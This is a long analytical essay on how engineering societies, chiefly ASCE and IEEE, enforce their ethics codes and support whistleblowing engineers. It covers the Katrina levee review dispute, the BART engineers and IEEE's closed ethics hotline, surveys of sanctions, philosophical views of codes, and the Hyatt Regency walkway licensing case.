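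In October 2007 Raymond Seed, a civil engineering professor at Berkeley, sent ASCE's president a 42-page letter accusing the society of colluding with the Corps to undermine independent investigations. Sturgis (2007), in *NOLA levee investigator charges engineer group, Army Corps with unethical behavior*, reports Seed's account of a meeting during his team's first week in Louisiana. Seed said ASCE's deputy director and a senior Corps scientist spent four hours trying to stop the team from speaking at a news conference the next day, and that during the argument someone passed round a handwritten note that read only "Coverup!!" He also called the Corps' funding a conflict of interest. Sturgis gives the sum as $2 million, but the Associated Press and the trade magazine ENR put it at $1.1 million.

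Seed knew the evidence well, but he was also involved in the dispute. He had worked on a rival investigation funded by the National Science Foundation, and ASCE officials had objected when his team gave reporters early opinions about the causes. The Corps denied a cover-up. Its director of civil works, Major General Don Riley, said "We live behind our work," pointing out that the Corps' own people lived in New Orleans.

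The local group Levees.org also said that the Corps had paid ASCE to give slide presentations that minimised the Corps' role. ASCE replied that it had paid all the expenses of those presentations itself, according to C+S Engineer's *Group accuses ASCE of wrongdoing in Katrina investigation*.

A good deal of money and reputation depended on how much the Corps was to blame. Rogers and colleagues (2015), who included Seed and the research director of Levees.org, later wrote that the Corps had misinterpreted a load test on sheet piles, the steel sections driven into the ground to support a floodwall. The Corps concluded that the piles needed to go only 17 feet deep, instead of between 31 and 46 feet. The decision saved about $100 million and made the walls much less reliable.

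ASCE responded to Seed's letter with two inquiries. A task force under Sherwood Boehlert, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, examined the society's procedures and reported in September 2008. It faulted ASCE for having no conflict-of-interest policy. It recommended that ASCE itself pay for investigations costing less than $1 million, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, channel the money for larger ones and oversee them. The task force did not rule on Seed's accusations, and it still called ASCE the "single best organization" for such work, as Construction Equipment Guide (2008) reported. Rosenthal, in *Critics call for an ASCE ethics policy*, welcomed the report on behalf of Levees.org, which she had founded. She read it as a rebuke to ASCE for taking money directly from the body under review and for exerting too much control over the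 investigators.

The accusations against individuals went to ASCE's Committee on Professional Conduct, which spent 13 months interviewing people and reading thousands of emails. In April 2009 it announced that it would bring no charges. ENR's *Internal Review Clears Society of Ethics Violations* quotes ASCE's president, D. Wayne Klotz, saying that the profession "is stronger" for the debate.

The committee did find two errors in the press release, both described in a longer ENR report. The release described the storm surge in coastal Mississippi as higher than the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, when it was lower. It also cited the wrong hypothetical scenario for the losses New Orleans would have suffered without the floodwall breaches. The committee judged that the release had "inadvertently conveyed a misleading impression" of the role of engineering failures, and that a clarification two weeks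 later had not properly fixed the second error.

Both errors made the storm look more to blame and the engineering less. This is only weak evidence of bias, because two errors would both favour the Corps one time in four if each were equally likely to favour either side. The Corps's critics were also more likely to find errors in its favour. The committee's decision to bring no charges is hard to interpret, because a committee protecting the society would have cleared everyone, and so would an impartial one that found no misconduct. Former directors judged the conduct of the society's own staff and members, and the only outsiders involved had been asked about procedures.

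ASCE later published a manual for post-disaster investigations, based partly on the practices of about 20 other organisations. H. Gerard Schwartz, who chaired the committee that wrote it, told ENR that the manual put ASCE "beyond any suggestion of bias or conflict of interest." Written procedures can make bias harder, but they can't put a reviewer who takes money from the body under review beyond any such suggestion. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring outside review of some Corps projects. The GAO, the federal auditor, later recommended that the Corps improve its checks on the independence of the contractors who did these reviews.

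### Influence or caution

The Corps' $1.1 million grant was probably too small to make ASCE depend on it. It equals about 3 percent of the $34 million a year that the society's roughly 140,000 members at the time would have paid in dues at the 2024 rate of $245. The true percentage was somewhat higher, because dues were lower then and not every member pays the full rate. The Corps may have mattered more to ASCE as an employer of civil engineers and a client of the firms where many others work, and that influence would not appear in the society's accounts.

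Business standing did not protect the president of Metcalf & Eddy Limited or the firm head whom ASCE expelled over the Maryland kickbacks when the evidence was easy to get. But underbidding and bribery take work away from other firms, so a society that served its members' employers might have punished those offenses anyway. Cases of unsafe designs that saved clients money would better test whether ASCE served employers, but it has described hardly any.

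Fear of lawsuits is the main rival explanation. After Hydrolevel, a society's lawyers had good reason to recommend closer supervision of volunteers, and probably also fewer statements about anyone's product or competence. But ASCE was already punishing few if any members for unsafe work long before the antitrust suits of the 1970s, and it expelled Jakobsen and Payne in 1932 without any obvious worry that they would sue. Legal caution may have kept enforcement low in later decades, but it cannot explain why enforcement was low earlier. The lack of a safety duty in the code and the lack of complaints and evidence explain more of the whole period.

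Industry influence and fear of lawsuits should affect a society's behavior differently. A society that fears lawsuits should be reluctant to discipline anyone who can afford a good lawyer, whoever employs them. It should discipline people more readily where the law protects disciplinary committees from being sued, and it should still be willing to do things with little legal risk, such as publishing anonymous counts of complaints. A society under industry influence should be lenient mainly towards people whose employers matter to it, and legal protection should make little difference. Minutes would also help distinguish the two explanations if they recorded what the lawyers advised and whether committee members with ties to an employer stepped aside. Some decisions would still fit either explanation. The IEEE's suspension of its ethics hotline in 1997 is one, because giving advice can also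 create legal risk.

The most direct test would compare how often complaints with similar evidence lead to discipline when the member's employer has close ties to the society and when it does not. Suppose that half the complaints against unconnected members led to discipline, but only a quarter of those against connected members did. Even if the complaints were split equally between the two groups, a researcher would need about 115 in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. ASCE averaged ten complaints a year around 2011, and at that rate collecting enough would take more than 11 years.

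## How IEEE treated engineers who reported dangers, 1972 to today

The hotline that IEEE closed in 1997 was part of a long effort by some members to get the society to support engineers who report dangers. Engineers who disclose dangers, as a code tells them to, can be fired for it, and a society that never helps them will probably hear from few of them. The effort began with three engineers who lost their jobs at the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new rail network around San Francisco.

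### The BART engineers

Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder worked for BART while Westinghouse developed the automatic control system for BART's trains under a $26 million contract. Starting in 1969, Hjortsvang wrote his managers five critical memos. He predicted that when the whole system was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Managers gave Blankenzee, a programmer, vague answers and warned him not to become a "troublemaker." Bruder, an electrical engineer, objected to how BART and its contractors supervised testing and to opening dates he considered unrealistic.

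In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Stephen Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reconstructed what happened next from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles. By his account, the three engineers went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, in late 1971, and Helix took the dispute to the press. In February 1972 the board sided with management, probably by ten votes to two. BART's managers then worked out who had approached Helix and told all three to resign or be fired. They refused, and on 3 March BART dismissed them without giving written reasons.

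Later studies, including one for the state legislature and one by a panel of senior engineers, broadly confirmed the three men's concerns. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began passenger service, the control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people.

The California Society of Professional Engineers, to which Bruder belonged, was the first society to help. It investigated and reported to the State Senate, and it considered going to court for the men but never did. IEEE became involved after Unger published his account in September 1973. In March 1974, its Committee on Social Implications of Technology voted unanimously for IEEE to intervene in the case. The committee also wanted permanent procedures for supporting engineers in the same position, possibly through lawsuits and public condemnation of employers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key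 Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, an article by Unger, Walter Elden and other volunteers. IEEE also adopted a new ethics code that year, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) traces to the BART case.

The three engineers had sued BART for $885,000. On 9 January 1975 IEEE filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider to a lawsuit advises the court. Its lawyers left the facts of the case alone and asked the judge to admit evidence of professional ethics and to accept this argument:

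1. An engineer is obliged to protect public safety.
2. Every engineer's employment contract therefore contains an implied term that the engineer will protect it.
3. An employer who fires an engineer for doing so breaches the contract.

If the court had accepted IEEE's argument, the duty to protect the public would also have limited what employers could do, even if they had not agreed to a code.

Soon after IEEE filed the brief, BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000, and the three engineers accepted less than a tenth of what they had claimed, so no court ruled on the brief. Elden, in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, credits the brief with bringing about the settlement. The timing fits, but the engineers also had reasons to accept a low offer, because they were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. The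 settlement left no precedent, so protection for engineers like them depended on later cases and statutes, including recent laws that cover some AI companies' staff. Through at least 2003, IEEE filed no other such brief, although it had approved several for cases that had not yet reached the right stage.

### One committee for discipline and support

In 1977 IEEE's leaders disagreed about how to enforce the new code. Members of the Board of Directors wanted procedures only for disciplining people who broke it. The United States Activities Board, which represented American members, also wanted to help people whose jobs were at risk because they had followed it. They compromised in 1978 by setting up the Member Conduct Committee to do both. IEEE's policy left the Board of Directors free to decide whether a member deserved help.

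Although IEEE can punish its members in discipline cases, it has no power over the employer a member accuses in a support case. It can investigate, take a public position or file a brief, but it can't make the employer rehire the member. Support may still improve enforcement, because an engineer who expects help is more likely to report a danger.

The Member Conduct Committee's first support case concerned Virginia Edgerton, who worked on a computer program for New York City's police dispatch system. She wrote a memo warning that the program might slow the response to emergency calls, and lost her job. The committee recommended supporting her, and the board agreed in 1979. She did not get her job back, and the city did not acknowledge any problem with its emergency system, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*. The committee did not publicise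 the case, but the Committee on Social Implications of Technology did.

After that, the support function was almost dormant for 18 years. IEEE used its disciplinary function once in that time, Unger wrote in his 1999 article *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support*. At ASCE's later rate of about 3.5 disciplined members per 100,000 a year, a society half the size of IEEE in 1999, when it had 330,000 members, would have disciplined about 100 people in 18 years. Better behavior by electrical engineers is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Unger blames the disuse of the support function on a lack of publicity, and says that the overwhelming majority of members did not know that IEEE had an ethics code or any way of supporting it.

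### The ethics hotline

In November 1994, after a review of about two years, the Board of Directors endorsed a plan to send members the code with their membership cards, publish regular articles on ethics, and develop a hotline and a fund for engineers in trouble. IEEE set up an Ethics Committee in 1995 to carry out the plan. Unger, who chaired the committee in 1997 and 1998, answered many of the hotline's calls himself.

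The hotline opened in August 1996, and most people contacted it by email. IEEE's staff answered routine questions and passed the rest to volunteers on the committee, who tried to reply within a few days. The volunteers had refined their procedures with IEEE's attorneys. They offered suggestions but gave no legal advice, never told anyone what to do and never claimed to speak for IEEE.

One or two people a week got in touch, which makes roughly 50 to 100 over the hotline's year of operation. Some complained that reviewers had misused their papers or that authors had failed to credit them. Others reported illegal or dangerous conduct at work:

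- An engineer found that his company's respirator for infants had a misplaced relief valve, which could expose them to dangerously high lung pressure.
- A hospital's software team was so far behind on a monitoring system for intensive care that it planned to cut back on testing.
- A university official fired an engineer who insisted on emergency exit lights that the law required.
- Managers told an engineer to falsify test results on computer chip wafers in order to defraud the supplier.
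- A company was building its products on other firms' software without licences.

These accounts come from the callers. Unger (1999) acknowledges in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases* that the committee had not carefully investigated most of its cases and did not know how most of them ended. The volunteers told some people who seemed to have been badly treated that their case would be very hard to make and that they should probably look for another job.

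The volunteers suggested that others apply to the Member Conduct Committee, which recommended support in two of the five cases above. IEEE's Executive Committee approved both, the first approvals since Edgerton's. In one year, a hotline that few members knew about had produced two support cases, compared with one in the previous 18 years.

Salvador Castro was one of the engineers the hotline helped. He had found a defect in a breathing device for infants, and his employer refused to fix it and fired him. Mal Benjamin, a volunteer and medical engineer, met Castro and concluded that his request had merit. The board later voted to support Castro and to enter his case when it reached the courts. IEEE Spectrum dates the case to 1988, but Castro cannot have used the hotline before 1996, and *IEEE’s Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, on the engineering history wiki ETHW, reports that the case reached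 the Member Conduct Committee in 1998. According to IEEE Spectrum's profile of Elden, the case was still in court in Pennsylvania in 2021.

### The argument over liability

In July 1997 a staff official of IEEE's Insurance Committee told Unger by email that the committee considered the hotline too risky and would recommend closing it. The Executive Committee closed it in August, with immediate effect and without hearing from the Ethics Committee. By Unger's account, none of the calls had caused IEEE any trouble.

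After the Hydrolevel ruling on volunteers, the lawyers worried that an employer might claim IEEE had encouraged an engineer to damage the employer's business, or that an engineer might sue over bad advice. Unger accepted that a lawsuit was possible, and he expected to be among the first defendants because he was one of the people answering calls. He and his colleagues asked organisations with more experience how likely a lawsuit was.

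| Organisation | Advice it gave | Lawsuits reported |
|---|---|---|
| American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, ethics line | More than 7,000 calls a year | None |
| The same institute, tax line | More than 50,000 queries a year | None |
| American Association of University Professors | Help with problems at work, for many decades | None |
| American Civil Liberties Union | Tens of thousands of calls a year | None by a caller |

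When Unger described the IEEE attorneys' concerns to the accountants' lawyer, the lawyer asked, "did they cite any cases?" Even one year of 7,000 ethics calls without a lawsuit would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one call in 2,300 leads to one. If IEEE received 100 calls a year, it could then expect less than one lawsuit every 23 years.

That estimate assumes that the two hotlines' calls were equally risky. An accountant asking what a rule means is probably less likely to cause a lawsuit than an engineer accusing a company of endangering infants. The civil liberties group's answer also leaves out lawsuits by the people its callers complained about. The professors' association is the closest comparison, because it advised people in conflict with their employers. Its lawyer said this advice had never led to a lawsuit.

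Insurance might have settled the matter. The Ethics Committee had asked for several months to meet the Insurance Committee and received no answer. Unger then learned from IEEE's staff that they had started negotiating for coverage, but the Executive Committee had told them to stop. In September 1997 the Executive Committee appointed a task force to review the Ethics Committee's work. At the task force's request, the Insurance Committee obtained bids from two insurers. One bid was about $5,000 a year for $1 million of coverage, or around 1.5 cents per member. To profit at this price, the insurer must have expected claims to average less than one full payout every 200 years.

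The task force reported in February 1998 that the Ethics Committee was doing an excellent job and recommended reopening the hotline immediately. According to Unger's article, the treasurer replied that the Insurance Committee found the policies unsatisfactory, but did not explain why, and added that IEEE's attorneys thought the hotline too risky. The vice president for technical activities suggested that the Ethics Committee's bylaw might not allow a hotline, although the same board had approved both the bylaw and the hotline. IEEE's president then made Unger leave the room while the attorney spoke. The Executive Committee rejected the recommendation, and when Unger asked for a copy of the report, he was told that it effectively did not exist.

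The treasurer may have had good reasons. A million dollars would not have covered a loss like ASME's, and a policy can exclude the claims a hotline is most likely to attract. But IEEE carried no liability insurance for its technical standards work, the activity that had got ASME into trouble, because insurers charged so much for it. It accepted a larger legal risk for work it valued more. Liability can explain why the officers hesitated, but not why they stopped looking for insurance before they knew the price.

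The support fund failed in a similar way. It would have used members' donations to help engineers in trouble for following the code. IEEE's attorney worried that such payments could threaten the society's tax exemption, and advised asking the tax authorities for a ruling, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The Ethics Committee agreed, but then heard a new objection that the request might prompt the authorities to look into IEEE's other activities. The professors' association had the same tax status and had run a similar fund for over 40 years.

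### IEEE's reasons for staying out of disputes with employers

IEEE never published a reason for ending these services, according to the volunteers' 2017 article. The volunteers had asked its executive director, governance staff and the committee for one and received no answer. The closest thing to an official reason is a remark by Wally Read, IEEE's president in 1996, who told the Member Conduct Committee in 1998 that IEEE should not be involved in ethical disputes between employers and employees. Elden, who was on the committee at the time, recalls the remark in ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*.

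*Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (Herkert, 2004) reports that opponents of ethics support often cited liability, and that some did not want IEEE to mediate between members and their employers. Herkert sees the second concern as a sign of corporate influence. Many leaders of engineering societies have moved from technical work into management, and companies often pay for their staff to take part in the societies. Utility executives gained control of IEEE's predecessor in much the same way.

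IEEE may have had a more innocent reason for limiting its support. Its members include managers as well as the engineers who work for them, and it can't compel either side to produce evidence. If it publicly backed an engineer who turned out to be wrong, it could damage the reputation of a colleague who had done nothing improper. This is a fair objection to court briefs and public condemnation, but a much weaker one to a hotline whose volunteers gave private advice and took no public position.

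In 1998 Martha Sloan, a former IEEE president who had chaired the Member Conduct Committee, proposed a conflict resolution service as a compromise. It would have provided advice, mediation and experts to investigate, and would have worked with the association of corporate ethics officers. The proposal never reached the board. If IEEE's officers had mainly wanted to avoid taking sides, one might expect them to have at least considered it.

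Almost everything known about these meetings comes from people who lost the argument, and the task force's report might reflect better on the officers. But the rules IEEE adopted afterwards are consistent with Read's objection. They restrict the committee's dealings with employers regardless of the legal risk in a particular case.

### The bans on advice and employer disputes

In 1998 IEEE shortened the terms of members of its Ethics and Member Conduct Committees and barred the Ethics Committee from advising individuals. It merged the two committees in 2001. Under the bylaws, the combined Ethics and Member Conduct Committee could still discipline members and consider requests for support. Like ASCE's committee, it depended on complaints, but neither it nor its members could "solicit or otherwise invite complaints" or advise individuals.

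In 2005 the board added a sentence to the committee's operations manual saying that the committee "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes." *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (Elden, 2015) reports that Elden asked a senior staff manager whether this referred only to union bargaining, and she replied that it also covered professional and ethical disputes. A former chairman told Elden that a staff member had been briefing the committee on this limit since about 2000, and that no such dispute had reached the committee during his own six years there. Staff screened requests before the committee saw them, so engineers may still have asked for help.

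The manual was hard to reconcile with the bylaws. Under one bylaw, as Elden quotes it, members were to send requests for support to this same committee, even if they contained allegations against employers. IEEE's (2022) bylaws still had a section on requests for support. Elden argues that the manual's ban is invalid because bylaws outrank a manual. He may well be right, but the staff who screened the requests followed the ban.

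Engineers could still get advice elsewhere. In 1999 the Online Ethics Center, then at Case Western Reserve University, opened a helpline that Elden says essentially replaced IEEE's. A university helpline could offer the same advice but probably had less influence with employers. Unger thought managers find it much harder to dismiss a worried engineer when they know a large society is interested in the case.

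### The 2021 reforms and the current reporting line

IEEE changed its complaints process on 1 April 2021, after a review by a committee on diversity, inclusion and professional ethics. The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021) describes three main changes. IEEE created a single place to report violations by phone or online, anonymously if the person preferred. It extended the deadline for reporting an incident from two years to five. It also set up a separate Conduct Review Committee to handle the reports.

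These changes improved the disciplinary process. A longer deadline is especially useful for a dangerous design, which may take years to fail, and anonymity helps an engineer who is afraid of her boss. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) listed environmental, health and safety problems among the things to report.

Under the current, narrower instructions, IEEE accepts reports only about its own business and activities, and refuses those about any other organisation, including members' employers. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* adds that the conduct must have "a clear connection to IEEE policies, operations, or interests." IEEE tells members who want help with an employer to find their own lawyer or consult the employer. It has dropped the environmental, health and safety category from its list, which now includes conference finances, plagiarism, campaigning in IEEE elections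 and serious violations of the ethics code. The reporting line cannot deal with urgent safety problems, and IEEE doesn't tell people who file reports how the review ended.

Suppose an IEEE member who manages a factory orders an engineer to falsify a safety test. He has broken the code, and IEEE could perhaps claim jurisdiction by arguing that he has harmed its reputation. But on the most natural reading of IEEE's reporting instructions, it would reject the report because the conduct is unrelated to IEEE's activities. For most dangers that engineers encounter at work, the chance that IEEE will accept jurisdiction is therefore probably close to zero. If the engineer asked for help, IEEE would, under the same instructions, refer her to a lawyer or back to the company whose manager gave the order.

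IEEE has suspended at least two members for violating provisions other than its ethics code's clause about public safety. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension for Peng Zhang, a senior member, after a hearing board found that he had violated the code's clause against harassment and bullying. The notice does not describe his conduct. IEEE also published a three-year suspension of Ronald Mahler. It cited provisions against injuring others by false or malicious action, from the 1990 ethics code and a code of conduct that IEEE (2014) approved. ASCE had expelled Jakobsen and Payne under a similar rule.

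Two notices can't show how often IEEE disciplines members, because its board decides case by case whether to announce a sanction. IEEE does not appear to have published any open count of its conduct cases for 2022 to 2026. In January 2026, it announced a report on publishing ethics in 2024, but readers need to sign in to see it (IEEE, 2026). The American Physical Society (APS) does publish its totals. Its *2025 Ethics Report* (2025) shows complaints rising from 17 to 33 in a year, which APS attributes to members being more willing to speak up. Fear of lawsuits is not a good reason for IEEE to withhold anonymous totals like these.

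## The 1980 survey of sanctions and the dispute over what codes are for

ASCE and IEEE do not appear to publish annual totals of their conduct cases, so anyone who wants to compare societies has to ask them. In 1980, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) published a survey by Rosemary Chalk, Mark Frankel and Sallie Chafer of the ethics activities of its affiliated societies, which then numbered 241. Chalk, Frankel and Chafer concluded that the societies had given professional ethics "little attention and only minimal resources," according to AAAS's 2000 conference report, *The Role and Activities of Scientific Societies in Promoting Research Integrity*. They also found that societies rarely stated the objectives of their ethical rules or explained the values behind them.

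If a society doesn't say what its code is for, it is hard to tell whether the code has failed. A code that never leads to punishment has failed if the society wrote it to punish wrongdoers, but it may not have failed if the society wrote it to teach newcomers or to give engineers something to cite in an argument with a manager.

A count of sanctions would not settle this either, because it depends on both the number of breaches and the chance that a breach is punished. Five sanctions a year could mean ten breaches with half of them punished, or 500 with one in a hundred punished. If fear of punishment made every member obey the code, there would be no sanctions at all. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of breaches from outside the society, such as the state licensing cases that never reach ASCE's ethics committee.

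### Later surveys of enforcement

Frankel returned to the subject in *Professional Societies and Responsible Research Conduct* (1993), deliberately picking societies that were doing something about research ethics, to give others ideas. Nine of them had detailed procedures for enforcing their standards. Their penalties ranged from a private reprimand to expulsion, and some could also require a member to accept supervision or further training.

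The historians' and political scientists' associations would not normally pursue a complaint while the matter was in court, which is also ASCE's general policy. The American Psychological Association said explicitly that a lawsuit would not stop it from considering a complaint. Associations can therefore choose whether to wait for the courts, though waiting may be prudent. The psychologists' association also required its ethics committee to publish a yearly account of the complaints it investigated and their outcomes.

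Frankel was mostly comparing written policies, which can differ greatly from what a society does. He described IEEE's offer to help members whose livelihoods were at risk because they had followed its code, but by then the board had approved such help only for Edgerton.

AAAS ran another survey in the fall of 1999. It approached 126 societies and got 46 usable replies, a response rate of 37 percent. Of these, 34 had some kind of ethics statement, but only about 11 required members to report misconduct. AAAS staff had chosen the societies because they seemed likely to be active in research ethics, so the results probably make societies in general look better than they are. The share of the 126 with an ethics statement could be anywhere from 27 percent, if none of the societies that failed to reply had one, to 90 percent, if all of them did.

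Many societies chose not to enforce their codes and used them mainly for education. Participants at the AAAS conference were cautious about enforcement because it is expensive, everyone involved in a review can be sued, and junior scientists may fear for their careers if they take part. They also considered it an open question whether enforcement deters anyone. When the American Sociological Association revised its code, its ethics committee found it hardest to decide whether to keep hearing grievances, but chose to continue.

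The Society for Neuroscience instead left enforcement of its publication guidelines to the institution sponsoring the research. This may be reasonable for faked data, since a university can obtain the laboratory records. It would work badly for an engineer whose employer has told her to falsify a safety test, because the employer would be judging its own order.

Very few of the societies had checked whether their efforts worked. Three said they conducted surveys, and two mentioned informal feedback. The societies rated publications and conference sessions among their most effective activities and ethics committees among the least effective. AAAS called these ratings "seat-of-the-pants judgments," and the ratings are too weak to show that committees are useless.

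### Ladd's objection to enforcing ethics

The 1980 survey report included an essay by the philosopher John Ladd, *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics*, which rejected the whole project of organised professional ethics. Ladd saw ethics as open-ended, critical thinking about what to do. In his view, people reach ethical principles through argument, so a committee cannot create them by a vote. A professional society that enforces a principle with hearings and penalties turns it into a legal rule, or something close to one. Members may then obey because they are told to, although ethics requires them to judge for themselves.

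Ladd also thought codes could do harm. A member who complies with every article may feel that nothing more is required. Codes tend to focus professionals on how they treat clients and one another, and to distract them from larger questions about how their profession affects society.

On this view, punishment should make little difference to how well engineers behave. Thoughtful engineers will object to a dangerous design anyway, and the threat of a penalty will at most get the others to follow the letter of the code. ASCE's first code, which the society used to expel Jakobsen and Payne, fits Ladd's warnings quite well.

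That history is of a society enforcing a bad code, so it can't show that enforcing a good one would be pointless. Evidence against Ladd would come from comparing two similar groups of engineers with the same safety duty, only one of which faced real penalties for ignoring it. If that group reported more dangers, including ones its code did not specifically mention, the penalties would have done more than make engineers follow the code's exact wording.

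Ladd's argument also gives no reason for a society to keep members who take bribes. Even if he is right that an enforced code is a kind of law, the society could stop calling its code ethics and still expel them under ordinary membership rules. His distinction does raise the question of who should write and apply rules meant to protect outsiders.

Some participants at the AAAS conference had a similar worry. One view presented was that people trained to do a job are the least able to see the harm it may cause, and that those likely to be harmed see it best. The conference report suggested that societies consider putting outsiders on their ethics committees, as state licensing boards already did.

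### Frankel's six functions

Frankel had a much higher opinion of codes than Ladd. He thought regulation could set only a minimum, while a profession could ask for more by appealing to its members' consciences and shared commitments. In his 1993 paper he listed six things that standards of conduct can do:

1. guide people who are unsure what to do in a morally ambiguous situation;
2. give colleagues and the public a basis for judging a professional's conduct;
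3. introduce new members to the profession's norms early in their careers;
4. create a system of monitoring, by making it a duty to report colleagues who misbehave;
5. make it easier to resist pressure to cut ethical corners;
6. influence courts, legislatures and agencies when they deal with allegations of misconduct.

Frankel was writing about research, but the list applies easily to engineering. IEEE tried to serve the sixth function when it filed its brief in the BART case.

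Most of these functions, such as guiding engineers and teaching students, could survive without sanctions. Monitoring is more fragile, because people will probably stop reporting colleagues if nothing ever comes of it. Frankel's account therefore predicts that an unenforced code will do fairly well at teaching and advising, but badly at bringing misconduct to light. Frankel also wanted enforcement, partly to warn potential wrongdoers that there would be "a price to pay for misconduct."

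Each of the six functions needs its own test, because a defender of codes can always respond to evidence against one by citing another. If people who have just read a code make the same decisions as people who have not, that counts against the first function. An experiment with students and professional software developers found no significant difference between those who had read a code and those who had not. The second function depends on societies judging their members fairly, and the AAAS conference participants accepted that a society may cover up misconduct to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit. If new members cannot say what their code requires, that counts against the third.

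### Davis and the engineer who is easy to replace

The philosopher Michael Davis centres his defence of codes on the fifth function. *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) begins with the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching because cold weather could stop the rockets' seals from working. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, at first agreed with them, but he changed his mind after his boss told him to think like a manager instead of an engineer.

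Davis argues that Lund should have gone on thinking like an engineer because a code is an agreement among members of a profession. If an engineer refuses to approve something unsafe purely out of personal conscience, the employer can easily find someone with a different conscience. If all engineers hold to the same standard, the next one will refuse too. Every engineer benefits from being able to say no, and Davis thinks it would be unfair to take that benefit while undercutting the colleagues who provide it. The obligation comes from fairness, so it doesn't depend on punishment.

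Suppose an employer asks one engineer after another to approve a dangerous design, and each refuses independently with probability q. On average, the employer has to ask 1/(1 − q) engineers to find one who agrees.

| Chance that each engineer refuses | Average number the employer must ask |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

Persuading half the profession to refuse barely inconveniences the employer. The protection becomes substantial only when nearly every engineer would refuse. Even then, an employer who knows which engineers are likely to give in can go straight to one of them.

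If Davis is right, engineers will refuse unsafe work even where nobody is punished, as long as they expect their colleagues to refuse too. He would be less likely to be right if employers routinely found willing replacements, or if engineers who knew that their colleagues had accepted the same code were no more likely to refuse than those who didn't. Lund's change of mind fits the prediction poorly, although Davis uses the case to show what Lund ought to have done. The ignorance of the code that Unger reported among IEEE members is a bigger problem for the theory, because people can't rely on an agreement they have never heard of. However, many engineers may have learned the same duty at university or through licensing.

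Successful refusals are also hard to find. If a manager backs down after two engineers object, there is no accident, no complaint and usually no public record. Resistance failed in most of the known cases, so those cases probably make codes look less useful than they are.

Davis's reasoning can be extended to companies that make safety promises, but the purpose of those promises is more easily defeated. A frontier AI company that delays a risky model gives up less if its rivals delay too. However, it takes only one rival to release such a model. If five companies each had a 90 percent chance of keeping the same promise, and decided independently, the chance that all five would keep it would be about 59 percent.

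### Unger and the cost of obeying a code

Unger, who led IEEE's Ethics Committee when the society closed its hotline, thought a code was meaningless if the society did nothing for the people who obeyed it. A society that tells engineers to report dangers but refuses to help them leaves its most conscientious members to face the consequences alone.

Suppose that breaking the code carries an expected penalty of $480, while reporting a danger carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal, which would cost the engineer $50,000. The expected cost of obeying the code is then $5,000, more than ten times the expected cost of keeping quiet. To close that gap through punishment alone, the society would have to raise the expected penalty more than tenfold. If its support for the engineer halved the risk of dismissal, the expected cost of obeying would fall by $2,500.

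Real engineers also care about the people who might be hurt. The three BART engineers raised their concerns without any promise of help from a society. This counts against the strongest version of Unger's view, that engineers will stay silent if their code comes with no support. On a more moderate version, some people will speak up anyway, but many more would if they expected help. The two requests for help that IEEE approved after calls to its hotline give this version some support. But those two engineers were already in trouble when they called, so their cases show an unmet need for help. They don't show that the prospect of help made anyone more willing to report a danger.

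Unger expected a society's interest in a case to make managers hesitate. His argument would be weaker if engineers with a society's support were dismissed as often, and recovered as little, as those without it. The outcomes for Edgerton and the BART engineers are not encouraging, but in both cases the society stepped in after the dismissal, when there was little left to protect. A society would have to get involved much earlier to have the effect Unger expected.

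Frankel found that fewer societies had procedures for supporting members than for disciplining them. The political scientists promised to rely mainly on "persuasion and vigorous protest." The only specific assistance he found in IEEE's procedures was a court brief, which an engineer can use only once the dispute has become a lawsuit.

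## Engineering licences and company auditors: discipline backed by law

Unlike professional societies, state licensing boards can compel evidence and stop a licensed engineer from practising. Since 2002, a board created by federal law has had similar powers over the firms that audit public companies.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell during a party and killed 114 people. Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm G.C.E. International, had put his professional seal on the structural drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan ran the project. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, describes how the design went wrong.

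In the original design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway beneath it. Each walkway's connections to the rods carried only that walkway's load. Havens Steel, the fabricator, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor walkway and another from that walkway to the second-floor one. The fourth-floor connections then had to carry both walkways, which doubled their load. Hoke writes that the finished design could bear only about 30 percent of the load the city required. With half the load on those connections, the original design could have borne about 60 percent, so it also broke the building code.

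Duncan approved the change without doing the calculations needed to show it was safe. When a technician asked about it, he replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept." He and Gillum had a good chance to find the mistake after the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that it had found the walkways satisfactory.

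Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984, after the federal National Bureau of Standards had investigated the collapse. A state commission held 27 days of hearings and, in a 442-page decision, found Duncan guilty of gross negligence and misconduct. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failings and also found him grossly negligent for sealing a drawing without making sure anyone had reviewed it. In January 1986 the board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the appeal court upheld the revocations two years later.

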